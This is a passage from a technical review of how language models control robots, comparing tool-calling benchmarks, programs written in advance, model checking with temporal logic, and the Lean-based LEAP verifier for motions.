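An engineer can also test the selector alone by giving it prepared scenes and comparing its calls with known good ones. *ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in nearly this way. Each model had eight functions for a simulated arm and 54 instructions, some of which required reasoning, such as throwing away the sourest and the biggest fruit. Every motion counted as successful if its arguments had the right format, and three other language models compared the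 calls with a reference solution. The scores, which include half credit for partial solutions, therefore measure the choice of functions, not physical performance. When the models chose one call at a time, Claude 4.1 Opus scored 93.5%, GPT-5 scored 85.2%, and Falcon-H1-7B, a small model that can run on a single graphics card, scored 14.8%.

A test like this needs no robot, so engineers could repeat it whenever they edit the guidance in P or replace the execution agent. If they replace the model, the tests of the tools remain valid, but engineers must collect all the evidence about selection again. With the same tools, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stacked the blocks in 40% of URAI's episodes and each of the two Claude models did so in 80%, though each figure is based on five episodes. An engineer who uses a model through a company's servers also depends on the company to keep that version available.

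### Deciding after each call or writing the program first

URAI's main evaluation covered five RoboDojo tasks: pouring a liquid, pouring balls, folding a shirt, swapping two blocks and stacking three. Each of four execution agents attempted five starting layouts per task. The agents succeeded in 53.0% of episodes with the tools, and in 18.0% when the same models controlled the robot directly by specifying one fingertip position or gripper setting at a time. The tools reduced the average number of motion calls per episode from 21–26 to 3.5–10.

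This comparison measures the combined benefit of tested motion code and fewer decisions. A second comparison uses the same tools throughout to isolate the effect of deciding between calls. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each inspected the scene, measured depths and tried dry runs, but could not move the robot. Each then wrote a program that called the same tools and ran without the model. The program could take new observations and branch on the tools' results. These programs succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes (24%), compared with 28 of 50 (56%) when the same models decided what to do after each call.

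The episodes form pairs with the same model, task and layout. In 17 pairs only the model that decided after each call succeeded, and in one pair only the program did. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 7,000. Half of the difference in successes comes from the block-swapping task, where the model succeeded in nine of ten episodes and the programs in one. Without that task, the model succeeded in 19 of 40 episodes and the programs in 11, a difference that is still unlikely to be due to chance.

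The block-swapping task also inflates the tools' advantage over direct control. Its tools include ready-made routines for placing a block on a mat and pressing a button, and the models solved it in 19 of 20 episodes with these tools and in none without them. On the other four tasks, the gap is smaller, with success rates of 42.5% with tools and 22.5% without. Five episodes per task and model are too few to compare the methods on any single task. The developers also wrote a special tool for pouring balls after a first round with the general pouring tool, though they developed it on separate layouts.

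*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason why programs written in advance do worse. After a failed insertion, a robot may need a closer view, a new estimate of the alignment or a different direction of approach. A programmer has to anticipate each case and write a rule for it, whereas a model can look at the new image and choose.

The results of Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. In their tests, no properly formatted motion could fail, so a model had few surprises to react to. Three of the four large models (Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1) each scored within six points of their short-program score when using single calls. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly gained from single calls, rising from 73.1% to 87.0%. However, the two methods differed less than in URAI, because each program covered only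 one subtask and a planning model kept control between subtasks.

### Whether tested behavior carries over to the robot

Hu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their work on COAP. They argue that if a model decides at run time, a regression check approves changes that only steer the model, so "the tested behaviour may not be the behaviour at runtime". A frozen program applies the same rules in every run. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), researchers froze each program before evaluation, then ran it on a physical robot for one of eight manipulation tasks, with no person or coding agent involved. New observations changed the values the program computed but not its decision rules.

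Repeated attempts at the same scene support part of this argument. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models three attempts at each of 25 simulated tasks, with the same starting scene for all three. The models called basic robot functions directly or wrote programs during the attempt. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts and solved 22 tasks at least once. It therefore failed 11 of its 66 attempts at those 22 tasks. Each of these tasks could have had at most two failures, so at least six had both a success and a failure from the same starting scene.

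Based on these totals, two randomly chosen attempts at the same task would have different outcomes between 16% and 29% of the time. Identical programs also had different outcomes in about 10% of the paired runs in RATs, described earlier. The tasks and functions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the model's choices probably add to the variation that already comes from the simulator.

But consistent behavior on tested scenes doesn't guarantee correct behavior in new ones. On RoboDojo's generalization tasks, COAP's success rate on randomized layouts was 70% of its rate on standard ones. For GPT-6 Astra, which chose tools through the benchmark's own interface, the randomized-layout rate was 87% of its standard-layout rate, according to the leaderboard figures in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*. However, GPT-6 Astra started from a much lower rate. Across both kinds of layout, it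 succeeded in 30.5% of trials on these tasks, compared with 65.7% for COAP.

COAP's results and URAI's comparison don't contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of program. URAI's programs came from a single planning session and first moved the robot in the scored attempt. COAP's programs went through many rounds of testing and repair. An experiment to decide between the two views would give both designs the same tools, development time and practice layouts. Some coding agents would write programs and repair them under a regression check, and others would revise the tools and guidance for a model that chooses the next function after each call. Researchers would then freeze both designs and run them several times on new layouts, some with unfamiliar objects and rooms.

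If Hu and colleagues are right, the programs should match their earlier test results more closely. If the model's main advantage is making decisions between calls, it should do better at least where the scenes differ most from those used in development. Reliably detecting a difference between 60% and 70% success would require about 350 independent episodes per condition, seven times as many as in URAI's comparison.

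A third condition could combine the two designs. Lai and colleagues' programs, described earlier, did somewhat better when a language model could step in after a failure. Jia and colleagues let a model submit a short batch of measurements, arm movements and gripper commands. The batch stops and returns control to the model if a measurement fails or the arm misses its target. On five task setups with physical robots, this version succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, compared with 47 of 50 for the version without batches, and took less than half as long on average. An engineer can test the stopping rules beforehand, for example by leaving out a depth value, but the model writes new batches in every trial.

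### Large functions and small ones

How many decisions a model must get right depends on how much each function does. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CaP-X* with 12 language models that wrote robot programs for seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. They ran 100 trials per task in each of eight tiers. In tiers S1 to S4 the model writes one program, and in M1 to M4 it can revise its code over several turns.

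| Tier | Functions | Information for the model |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | large | exact object positions from the simulator |
| S2 | large | positions estimated from camera data |
| S3 | small | camera data, with examples of how to use each function |
| S4 | small | camera data, no examples |
| M1 | large | printed output and error messages after each turn |
| M2 | large | the same, plus the current camera image |
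| M3 | large | as M1, plus a written description of what changed in the scene |
| M4 | small | as M3, with usage examples |

A large function such as `sample_grasp_pose("red cube")` returns a gripper position and orientation that the program can use directly. With small functions, the program has to find the cube's pixels, request possible grasps, convert them from the camera's coordinates to the room's, choose one and compute the joint angles. Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1.

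Only the step between S3 and S2 changes the size of the functions. Lyu and colleagues object that the tiers vary several kinds of help together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each. In this step, the mixing probably hides part of the benefit of large functions, because S3, which has the smaller functions, also includes usage examples. Those examples helped almost every model, and S2 has none.

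For comparison, seven of the researchers wrote programs with the same functions and repaired them until they averaged 88.5%, which no model matched in a single attempt at tier S4. This took them a few hours for simple tasks and two to three weeks each for inserting a peg and passing an object between arms. Fu and colleagues also built an agent that uses small functions, revises its code over several turns and combines proposals from three models. It averaged 68.3% and did about as well as the human programs or better on four of the seven tasks, but it never inserted the peg. The fixed programs were ahead on average here, after people had tested and repaired them for up to weeks, while the untested programs in URAI's comparison were far behind. Time for testing and repair may therefore matter as much as whether a model is present at run time.

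Large functions also restrict what a program can do. In a spill-wiping task, one model used the small functions to build a series of fallbacks. The program prompted a vision model to point at the "brown spill" and used that point to outline the area. If this failed, it searched for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid". A program with only a large function for locating objects could try other words, but it could not switch to another detection method because the function fixes the method.

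A small menu of large functions makes the choices between functions easier to test. URAI's 13 tools form 169 ordered pairs, including each tool followed by itself. An engineer could look for bad hand-offs by running every pair on 20 simulated scenes, for a total of 3,380 runs. This test would cover every immediate hand-off in the 4.8 million possible six-call sequences, though only for the scenes and arguments tried, and it would miss faults that appear only after three or more calls.

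The functions then become the hard part to test. A pick-and-place tool needs tests with many shapes, positions and kinds of clutter, and each test needs a simulator or a robot. A small function that converts one description of a rotation into another has an exact answer, which a computer can check in milliseconds. Such tests are useful because the models in Fu and colleagues' experiments sometimes made mistakes when they had to write these conversions themselves. Given written feedback, Gemini 3 Pro could do as well with small functions as with large ones, but it did so by writing code during the trial, which nobody could test in advance.

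The menu may also offer no sequence of calls that solves the task, as with the shirt in URAI. A person can find such a gap by trying the task with the available tools before attributing the failure to the model. Filling the gap means changing a shared function, so earlier uses of that function then need regression tests. URAI's evaluation used the revised pick-and-place tool only for folding and the original for stacking blocks, so it didn't test whether the revised tool still stacks blocks.

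## Model checking robot programs written by language models

If a language model writes a robot's whole program before the robot runs, software can search every order of calls the program allows. Yang and colleagues built such a check for short Python programs. Their checker combines the program with a model of everything the robot's sensors might report, then looks for a run that breaks a rule written in temporal logic. A foundation model that picks each call while the robot works can't be checked this way, because there is no program to examine beforehand.

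### A four-line program and its violating run

The method divides the robot's functions into sensing functions, which return true or false, and action functions. Each function corresponds to a fact that is true or false at every step, such as "person" or "move". The following invented program, for a robot that patrols a warehouse, is short enough to check by hand:

```python
clear = not person_in_view()
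while True:
    if clear:
        move()
```

Each call to `move` drives the robot half a meter. The rule is G(person → X ¬move), which means that whenever a person is in view, the robot does not move at the next step.

Yang and colleagues' software first converts the program into an automaton, a chart of states and the permitted transitions between them. It parses the code into a tree that records which lines are nested inside others, then applies a built-in conversion rule to each keyword, such as `while` or `if`. It cannot convert a structure it has no rule for. The patrol program needs three states: Read (line 1), Move and Wait. From Read, the automaton goes to Move if nobody is in view and to Wait otherwise. It then stays in that state forever, because nothing updates `clear`.

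The environment model has one state for every combination of sensed facts, and any state can follow any other. A single fact gives two states, "person" and "no person", while ten facts would give 1,024. The model puts no limits on how people walk, so someone may appear or vanish at any step.

The software then pairs the two models. A combined state (p, q) consists of a program state p and an environment state q, and the transition

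(p, q) → (p′, q′)

exists if the program can go from p to p′ when the sensors report q, and the environment can go from q to q′. Three program states and two environment states make six combined states. A model checker searches them for a run that breaks the rule, and finds this one:

| Step | Program state | Person in view | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | no | `clear` becomes true |
| 2 | Move | yes | a person steps in during the first half meter |
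| 3 | Move | yes | the robot drives on and breaks the rule |

This run is the counterexample. It also points to the repair, since the program never looks again between steps 2 and 3. The corrected program calls the sensing function inside the loop:

```python
while True:
    if not person_in_view():
        move()
```

Now Move always leads back to Read. Every move directly follows a reading that found nobody, so the robot never moves in the step after one with a person in view. This argument covers infinitely many runs, including those in which people come and go at every step.

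Under the permissive environment model, a proof covers every sequence of sensor readings, but the checker may also reject a program because of a sequence that cannot occur, such as one in which a wall disappears. An engineer can restrict the model to rule out such sequences, but the proof then also depends on those restrictions being correct.

### Faults found and the gain from fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write programs that make an outdoor wheeled robot turn right at an intersection. One program checked for pedestrians, stopped, and then drove on without checking again. Model checking found a counterexample in which a second pedestrian arrives after the robot stops. On the physical robot, this program drove while a pedestrian was in view. Another program for the same task passed model checking.

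An indoor robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge, under a rule that it could ask for help only when both a person and the backpack were present. One program had the robot ask a person for help and, if that person said no, ask the next person without checking that the backpack was still there. The first person might have taken the backpack, a case that a tester would be unlikely to stage.

The check also produces training data without human labels. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 100 pairs of a driving task and a program that had passed the check. On new driving tasks, the probability of obeying the rules rose by more than 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. Putting one worked example in the prompt did equally well without training. On other robots, the average gain from fine-tuning was 30 percent. In a November 2025 revision, Yang and colleagues report that training only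 on the parts of programs takes half as long as training on full programs.

A robot that does nothing satisfies rules that only prohibit things, so these gains don't establish that the fine-tuned model completes more tasks. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem in factory control, where sabotaged programs that never finish would have satisfied the obvious safety rule for a valve.

### When verified programs break a rule together

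Yang and colleagues state a theorem that, for safety properties, engineers can verify short programs once and then join them freely, without checking each long program from scratch. A safety property is a rule whose violation always shows within a finite stretch of the run. "The robot never hits a wall" is such a rule, but "the robot eventually arrives" is not, because a robot that has not arrived yet still could.

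Take a safety property and two programs, with transitions that lead from states of the first program to starting states of the second. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Each program satisfies the property by itself.
2. Take any finite run w that has not broken the property, and any joining transition from a state q to a state q′. Adding the facts true at q and then those true at q′ to the end of w does not break the property either.

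The conclusion is that the joined program satisfies the property. Repeating the argument extends it to any number of programs.

Program A is "look, move" and program B is "move, look". Each obeys the rule "never two moves in a row", or G(move → X ¬move), but A followed by B gives "look, move, move, look", which breaks it. The theorem does not apply to A followed by B because the second assumption excludes this case. The joining transition goes from a move to a move, and adding two consecutive moves to any run breaks the rule.

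Yang and colleagues do not mention any such condition in the abstract of the 2025 revision. They write that "any arbitrary combination" of verified programs will also be safe, but A followed by B is a counterexample to that wording.

The exclusion also depends on how the model represents the join. In the 2024 version, the conversion gives every automaton a starting state in which no action takes place. If joining two automata keeps that state, the model contains an idle step between the two moves. The model checker would then find no violation, even though the real robot moves twice in a row.

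A different rule exposes an error in the 2024 theorem. Suppose the robot may make at most one move in total, and it runs B and then A, which gives "move, look, look, move". Each program makes one move, so each obeys the rule alone. The join consists of two looks, which cannot break the rule whatever came before, so the second assumption also holds. But the joined program moves twice, which breaks the rule. The error in the published proof is the step from the second program being safe by itself to its part of the joined run being safe, because whether its move is allowed depends on what the first program did.

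The theorem does hold for rules that concern a single step or two neighboring steps, because any two neighboring steps of the joined run lie inside the first program, inside the second, or across the join, and the assumptions cover all three cases. All seven rules in Yang and colleagues' experiments are of this kind. For a rule that depends on a longer stretch of the run, such as a limit on retries, an engineer can check the joined program as a whole or give the second program a precondition about earlier steps, such as "no move so far".

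### Running the program in a symbolic world

Testing a program on chosen cases takes less effort than proving something about every case. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboEval, a benchmark that runs generated programs in a simulator without physics. Each simulated world is a list of rooms, objects, people and the answers those people will give. The programs may call eight functions, including `go_to`, `ask`, `say` and `pick`, and the simulator records each call in order.

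RoboEval then checks this record against temporal conditions written by hand for each world. Suppose the robot has to go to Alice's office, ask her about lunch and, if she agrees, tell her to come to the lobby. The record must show the visit, the question and the message in that order in the world where she agrees, and no message in the world where she declines. Two short conditions are easier to write correctly than one formula that covers both answers. Unlike Yang and colleagues' prohibitions, RoboEval's conditions also require the robot to complete the task. For example, a robot asked to count the rooms that have no markers fails if it reports the right number without visiting every room.

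The benchmark has 16 tasks, each in five wordings. Five language models available in 2023 each wrote 50 programs for each of the 80 prompts. GPT-4 produced no correct program for one prompt, and StarCoder, a smaller open model, produced none for 39. Small changes in wording affected the results. For example, replacing "ask" with "inquire" could stop some models from calling the `ask` function. Programs failed most often on the instruction "come back and tell me". Many never stored the robot's starting position, so they had no place to return to.

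The simulator can also filter programs before they reach a robot. Each new program ran in five randomly varied worlds, and if it crashed or attempted something impossible, such as picking up a second object while already holding one, the model wrote another. All five models improved with this filter. It checks only whether a program can run, because a person still has to supply the conditions for success.

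RoboEval would probably miss the fault in the patrol program. Each person in its worlds has a location, and if nobody walks in during the run, reading the camera once works as well as reading it before every move. The number of possible worlds also grows quickly. In one task, the robot goes to every office, offers four snacks, and counts the savory choices. With three offices, each either empty or occupied by someone who picks one of the four snacks, there are 5³ = 125 possible worlds. RoboEval tests this task in four worlds.

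### A restricted language with checks during the run

VeBot builds part of the checking into the programming language. In *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs in a small language with conditions, loops and commands such as `goto 1, 4, 90;` and `grasp "bottle";`. A compiler rejects unknown symbols, wrong numbers of arguments, undefined variables and out-of-range values. It also enforces some orderings, such as allowing `goto` only after the command that starts mapping. The compiler reports the line number and cause of each error, and the model gets up to five rounds to repair the program.

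A program that compiles can still send the robot into a wall, so VeBot checks it again while the robot works. It follows the program's possible paths one command at a time and compares each command with the latest map. A `forward` command needs enough free space ahead, and a `grasp` needs an object within reach. VeBot runs the commands that pass, updates the map and continues. If a destination is in an unmapped area, the robot drives to the nearest known reachable point and checks again from there.

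On 35 simulated household tasks, VeBot had a success rate above 88% with each of five language models. No other method exceeded 60%, including one that also returned errors to the model and added checks written by the model. Of 15 tasks on a physical robot, VeBot completed 14 with GPT-4o and 12 with Qwen-8B, a small model that can run locally. The best alternatives completed eight and five, respectively.

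These numbers should be read with caution because a task counts as a success if the program runs without program errors or run-time failures. A program that fetches the wrong bottle without a collision would pass. Li and colleagues mention a laboratory robot script that ran without errors only because it avoided the steps that had caused them, so it never performed the instructed operations.

VeBot's compiler has no rule about people, so it would accept a patrol program that reads the camera only once. The run-time check might still stop the robot if a person appears on the map as an obstacle. But VeBot can approve several commands together, and a person who steps in after the approval isn't on the map VeBot used. Nie and colleagues leave such unexpected changes to future work.

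### Whether "person in view" is true

All of these methods depend on facts from other software. As with the mug robot, a proof about the corrected patrol program stays valid even if the detector misses someone and the robot moves.

Suppose the detector misses a visible person in 2% of images, independently each time. If the person stays in view for 50 checks, the chance that the robot wrongly moves at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real misses tend to come in clusters, since someone who is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next. At the same miss rate, clustering leaves the average number of wrong moves unchanged but concentrates them in fewer encounters, so the robot might move toward the same person several times in a row.

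Sometimes the robot simply lacks a fact. NeSyRo, a system that Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, starts with a logical check of the generated program and then gives each function call a confidence score:

confidence = c × l

Here c is a language model's estimate that the call will succeed, and l is 1 if a planner finds that the known facts permit the call and 0 otherwise. If the score is too low, the system writes a short program to gather the missing fact, for instance by testing whether a drawer is locked. It applies the same checks to that program before running it. Ahn and colleagues report a 46.2% improvement in task success over *Code as Policies*. The method helps when a fact is recorded as missing, but if a detector wrongly reports that an aisle is empty, the planner treats the report as a known fact.

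### Whether `move` behaves as modeled

The automaton treats `move` as a label that lasts one step. In the corrected program, if a person steps into view just after the reading, the robot still completes the whole move with the person in front of it. The rule permits this because it applies from the next step. That may be acceptable when the move is half a meter, but if a programmer changes `move` to drive five meters, the automaton and the proof stay the same.

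A numeric check of each motion can limit its length and speed. Another solution is to derive the finite model from the robot's physics. Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* for a vehicle that has to reach a target without touching obstacles. Their software divides the possible positions and headings into small cells. For each cell and steering command, it uses the vehicle's equations of motion to compute every cell the vehicle might enter. Then it searches for a controller that avoids the obstacles in all these cases. If the equations are right, a controller that is safe in the finite model is also safe on the vehicle.

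Bayat and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn a description in ordinary language into coordinates for the boundaries, targets and obstacles, and a second copy of GPT-4o to compare the result with the description. They limited the two models to two rounds of correction. In longer exchanges, the first model sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid enough to pass the second model's check.

### Formulas that are valid and wrong

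A model checker can determine whether a program obeys a formula, but not whether the formula expresses what someone wanted. People make such mistakes too. One of the driving rules in the 2024 version of Yang and colleagues' paper reads

G(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop sign) → X ¬stop)

where ∨ means "or". The part before the arrow is true when there is a stop sign and neither a pedestrian nor a car. As printed, the rule therefore forbids the robot to stop at a stop sign on an empty road. The second "not" is presumably a misprint, since without it the rule would forbid stopping for no reason. A model checker would accept either version.

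*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models make errors of this kind. The models had to translate descriptions of planning problems, such as rearranging towers of blocks, into PDDL, a standard language for automated planners. A PDDL problem file lists the objects, their starting state and the goal. Since many files can describe the same problem, Zuo and colleagues wrote an algorithm that decides whether two files are equivalent. It adds every fact that the stated goal implies, turns each file into a graph of objects and relations, and tests whether the graphs match.

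A parser could read 96.1% of the files that GPT-4o wrote, and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. In about seven cases out of ten, a planner would return a correct plan for the wrong task. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Many of the errors came from adding object types that two of the three test domains don't use. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these types, so the 24.8% figure understates how often GPT-4o understood the goal.

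Language models can also mistranslate requirements into temporal logic. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model usually identified the individual facts but combined them wrongly, especially when the text only implied the timing. Small models can also get the syntax wrong. In tests for *LTLGuard* (2026), one compact model without extra tools wrote valid formulas 95.7% of the time and correct ones 68.5%, while another wrote valid formulas only 10% of the time.

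Newer models translate requirements much more accurately. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), the first translation was correct 83% of the time for GPT 5.2, 81% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. With five attempts, GPT 5.2 produced at least one correct formula 93% of the time, though someone would still have to identify it. All the models tended to drop a role from one requirement that gave different roles different permissions. For PDDL, *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports high accuracy on goals for testing video games, with some false positives and syntax errors.

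*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing temporal-logic scores with Planetarium's, because the benchmarks and scoring differ. It also proposes finding translation errors without a known correct answer by having a language model translate the same sentence into a formula twice, then using a model checker to search for a case that satisfies one formula and violates the other.

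For "don't move when someone is in view", the two translations might be G(person → ¬move) and G(person → X ¬move). If a person steps into view while the robot is moving and the robot stops at the next step, the run violates the first formula but satisfies the second. An engineer can decide whether that behavior is acceptable without reading either formula. Comparing the translations cannot reveal a mistake they share, such as covering only people when the rule should also cover forklifts.

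## Checking each motion against a written specification before the robot moves

Model checking covers the order of a program's calls but not the motion that each call produces. A numeric check covers the motion itself, including joint angles, speeds and grip force. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system built around such a check. The name stands for Lean-as-Policy, after Lean, a programming language also used to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. For each task, a language model writes only a Lean description of all the valid motions. A solver with no neural network then searches for a motion that fits the description, and a verifier checks this motion before the robot moves.

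### The set of valid motions

A robot can pick up a mug by the rim, the handle or the side, at many points on each and along countless paths. A code policy or a VLA outputs one of these motions. The Lean description, which Fan and colleagues call an action family, covers all of them through a list of conditions called rows. Each row has the form

g_i(q, θ) ≥ 0

where q is a motion, such as a series of joint angles with the moments at which the gripper opens or closes. The symbol θ stands for a scene, which assigns one exact value to every relevant quantity, such as the mug's position and mass. There are three kinds of rows, shown here with invented numbers:

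| Kind of row | Requirement for the mug | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | the mug ends at least 10 cm above the table | height − 0.10 ≥ 0 |
| Physics | friction can carry the mug's weight | 2μN − mg ≥ 0 |
| Robot limit | the third joint stays within 2.6 radians of its center | 2.6 − \|q₃\| ≥ 0 |

The physics rows come from a shared library of laws about geometry, contact, friction and dynamics. The laws contain no numbers, so the language model supplies them with their units. Lean rejects any row that mixes units, such as one that subtracts kilograms from newtons. Preferences such as a short path go into a separate objective that ranks the valid motions, so a slow motion can still be valid.

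The robot doesn't know the scene exactly. The language model therefore records each uncertain quantity as an interval, such as a mass between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms, together with the evidence for it. Θ is the set of all scenes that these intervals allow. The arm also doesn't follow commands exactly, so B_r(q) denotes all the motions it might perform when commanded to perform q, given a tolerance r. The valid motions for one scene are

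F(θ) = {q : g_i(q′, θ) ≥ 0 for every row i and every q′ in B_r(q)}

and the robust feasible set contains the motions that are valid in every possible scene:

F_rob = ⋂ F(θ), taken over all θ in Θ

Suppose the mug is somewhere between 40 and 42 centimeters from the robot's base. A grasp that works at 40 centimeters but knocks the mug over at 42 is outside the robust feasible set, although it is valid in some scenes.

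### One grip, checked for a range of mugs

Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of the mug, each with force N. If μ is the coefficient of friction, each finger can hold up to μN of weight. The mug doesn't slip as long as

2μN ≥ mg

where m is its mass and g is 9.81 meters per second squared. Suppose μ is at least 0.3, N is at least 7 newtons, and the mug weighs at most 0.40 kilograms. The worst case combines the lowest friction, the weakest grip and the heaviest mug. Friction can then carry 2 × 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 newtons, and the mug weighs 0.40 × 9.81 = 3.92 newtons. The row holds with 0.28 newtons to spare, and therefore holds for every other combination in the intervals. If someone fills the mug with water and its mass doubles to 0.80 kilograms, the same grip can still carry only 4.2 newtons in the worst case, against a weight of 7.85. The check fails.

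The worst case is harder to see in longer rows. The verifier uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values and carries these bounds through every calculation. It computes in whole numbers, so rounding can't turn a slightly negative result into a positive one. The robot then receives the exact joint angles that the verifier checked. An arm can often reach the same hand position with its wrist or elbow turned differently, so recalculating the angles after the check might produce an unchecked pose.

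Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, can also check on request a theorem that every row holds over the intervals. Fan and colleagues chose Lean because one definition can serve as the specification, run as the checker and appear in the theorem about the checker. A check written in Python would run quickly, but nobody could prove in Python what passing it guarantees.

### Certified plans and estimated plans

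The verifier certifies the plan if every row's lower bound is zero or more. A motion with a negative bound may still succeed. If the friction coefficient of the full mug is really 0.6, a grip of 7 newtons can carry 8.4 newtons and the mug stays in place. The verifier rejected the plan because it couldn't rule out a coefficient of 0.3.

Interval arithmetic can also reject a motion that is valid in every scene. Suppose a table's height h is between 0.70 and 0.75 meters, and a row compares the top of a 15-centimeter bottle with the top of a 12-centimeter mug on the same table:

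(h + 0.15) − (h + 0.12)

The difference is always 3 centimeters, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of h as unrelated. It subtracts the highest possible mug top, 0.87 meters, from the lowest possible bottle top, 0.85 meters, and gets a lower bound of minus 2 centimeters.

When the intervals are too wide for a certificate, the verifier can sample scenes at random and count how often every row holds. For the full mug, suppose N is exactly 7 newtons and μ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The grip holds if μ is at least 0.56, which happens in about 35% of scenes. If 35 of 100 samples pass, the 95% range for the chance of holding is about 26% to 45%. More samples would narrow that range, but they can't show whether real friction varies in the assumed way. If μ actually ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, the grip would never hold. Fan and colleagues label such plans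 "chance-estimated". Before each episode, they decide whether the robot may run plans whose estimated chance is above some threshold or only certified plans.

The solver can fail even when a valid motion exists, because it improves only a limited number of starting guesses step by step. A failure proves that no valid motion exists only if it comes from the check before the search, when the software bounds each row over all possible motions and scenes. If a row is negative everywhere, for example because the mug is beyond the arm's reach, no motion can satisfy the family as written.

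### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate doesn't prove that the intervals contain the true scene. Neural networks outline the objects and estimate their distances, and the language model sets the width of each interval. After a refusal, the language model may gather more evidence or revise the intervals and the physics rows, but not the goal. If it narrowed an interval without good evidence, the plan might pass even though the robot was no safer. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar weakness in code policies, which use the output of perception functions without checking it.

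The certificate also covers only the points along the path that the verifier checked. If an arm moves at 50 centimeters per second and the verifier checks its position every tenth of a second, the checked positions are 5 centimeters apart. The arm could hit a post 2 centimeters thick between two positions that both pass.

Checking whole stretches of time closes this gap. In *Serving Time*, Brei, Michaux and colleagues (2023) did so for an arm that carries a loose cup on a tray. Their software divides the motion into short time intervals and computes, for each, a set that contains every force the tray could exert on the cup during that interval. These sets allow for uncertain masses, as in LEAP. The cup must not lift off, tip or slip, and it doesn't slip as long as

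√(f_x² + f_y²) ≤ μf_z

where f_x and f_y are the sideways forces and f_z is the force pressing the cup and tray together. If the planner doesn't find a motion that passes within one second, the arm brakes along the previous plan. LEAP could presumably use similar sets, at the price of more computation and more refused plans.

A certificate also can't make up for a missing row. The language model writes the rows or takes them from the library, and the rest of the software adds none. If the family for the mug doesn't mention a wine glass next to it, a certified motion may knock the glass over. As with temporal-logic formulas, the proof can be correct even when the specification doesn't match what was intended.

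In LEAP's demonstration, the robot had to pick up a glass cup while keeping it within 2 degrees of upright. Rim, handle and side grasps were all valid for the empty cup. Adding water changed only the interval for the cup's mass. With the added mass, a rim grasp would have had to reach 26 millimeters down instead of 13, and a handle grasp would have needed 43 millimeters of a bar only 23 millimeters wide. Only the side grasp remained valid, and the robot used it to lift the full cup. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm directly, the gripper went into the water.

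However, Fan and colleagues didn't verify this demonstration end to end. A human operator set the grasps for the empty cup. For the full cup, Lean checked a 3-centimeter lift, but the operator then set a 6-centimeter lift and the finger openings without a further check.

### Results with and without a second attempt

Fan and colleagues ran 200 trials on LIBERO-PRO, which changes familiar tasks so that memorized motions fail. All methods used Claude Opus 5.5:

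| How the model controls the robot | Success |
|---|---|
| Chooses gripper movements directly | 48.0% |
| Writes Lean families, one execution | 61.5% |
| Writes Lean families, one replan allowed | 95.0% |
| Writes Python that can call a VLA trained on the original benchmark | 87.0% |

The replan accounts for most of LEAP's advantage over direct control, since it corrected 67 of the 77 failures. With only one execution, LEAP did worse than direct control on spatial arrangement tasks (82% against 90%). The methods differ in many ways besides the check, so the results don't show how much the verifier contributes by itself.

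On RoboDojo, LEAP succeeded in 73.8% of 420 trials, compared with 70.24% for COAP. LEAP's figure comes from 10 layouts per task and COAP's from 150, so the small lead is uncertain. Unlike COAP, LEAP was not developed at length on these tasks, but it uses a language model in every episode.

In this test, the robot executed only plans that Lean's kernel had certified, but 110 trials still failed. In each, either the verifier accepted no plan or the robot made certified motions without completing the task. On the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa365, which allowed repeated replanning, LEAP succeeded in 90.1% of trials.

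In a test on a physical robot, each system had to put one of three balls into a bowl and then put the bowl on a plate. LEAP completed 13 of 15 trials. GPT-6 Astra, controlling the gripper directly, completed 5 and never succeeded with the baseball. Part of this gap may come from the difference in models, since LEAP normally uses Claude Opus 5.5 to write its families.

### Judging motions from any source

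The verifier needs only a motion and a family, so the motion can come from a solver, a program, a neural network or a person. Fan and colleagues tested this with 30 motions, half of them successful, that people had recorded by steering the robot remotely through the ball tasks. Before the robot replayed each motion, LEAP predicted from the joint angles whether it would succeed, and all 30 predictions were right.

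Given the same input, GPT-6 Astra got 2 of 30 right, while random guessing would get about 15. A score so far below chance suggests a systematic error, which Fan and colleagues don't explain, so GPT-6 Astra is a poor baseline. LEAP's error rate could still be nearly 10% (the 95% upper confidence bound), and its result covers only three similar tasks.

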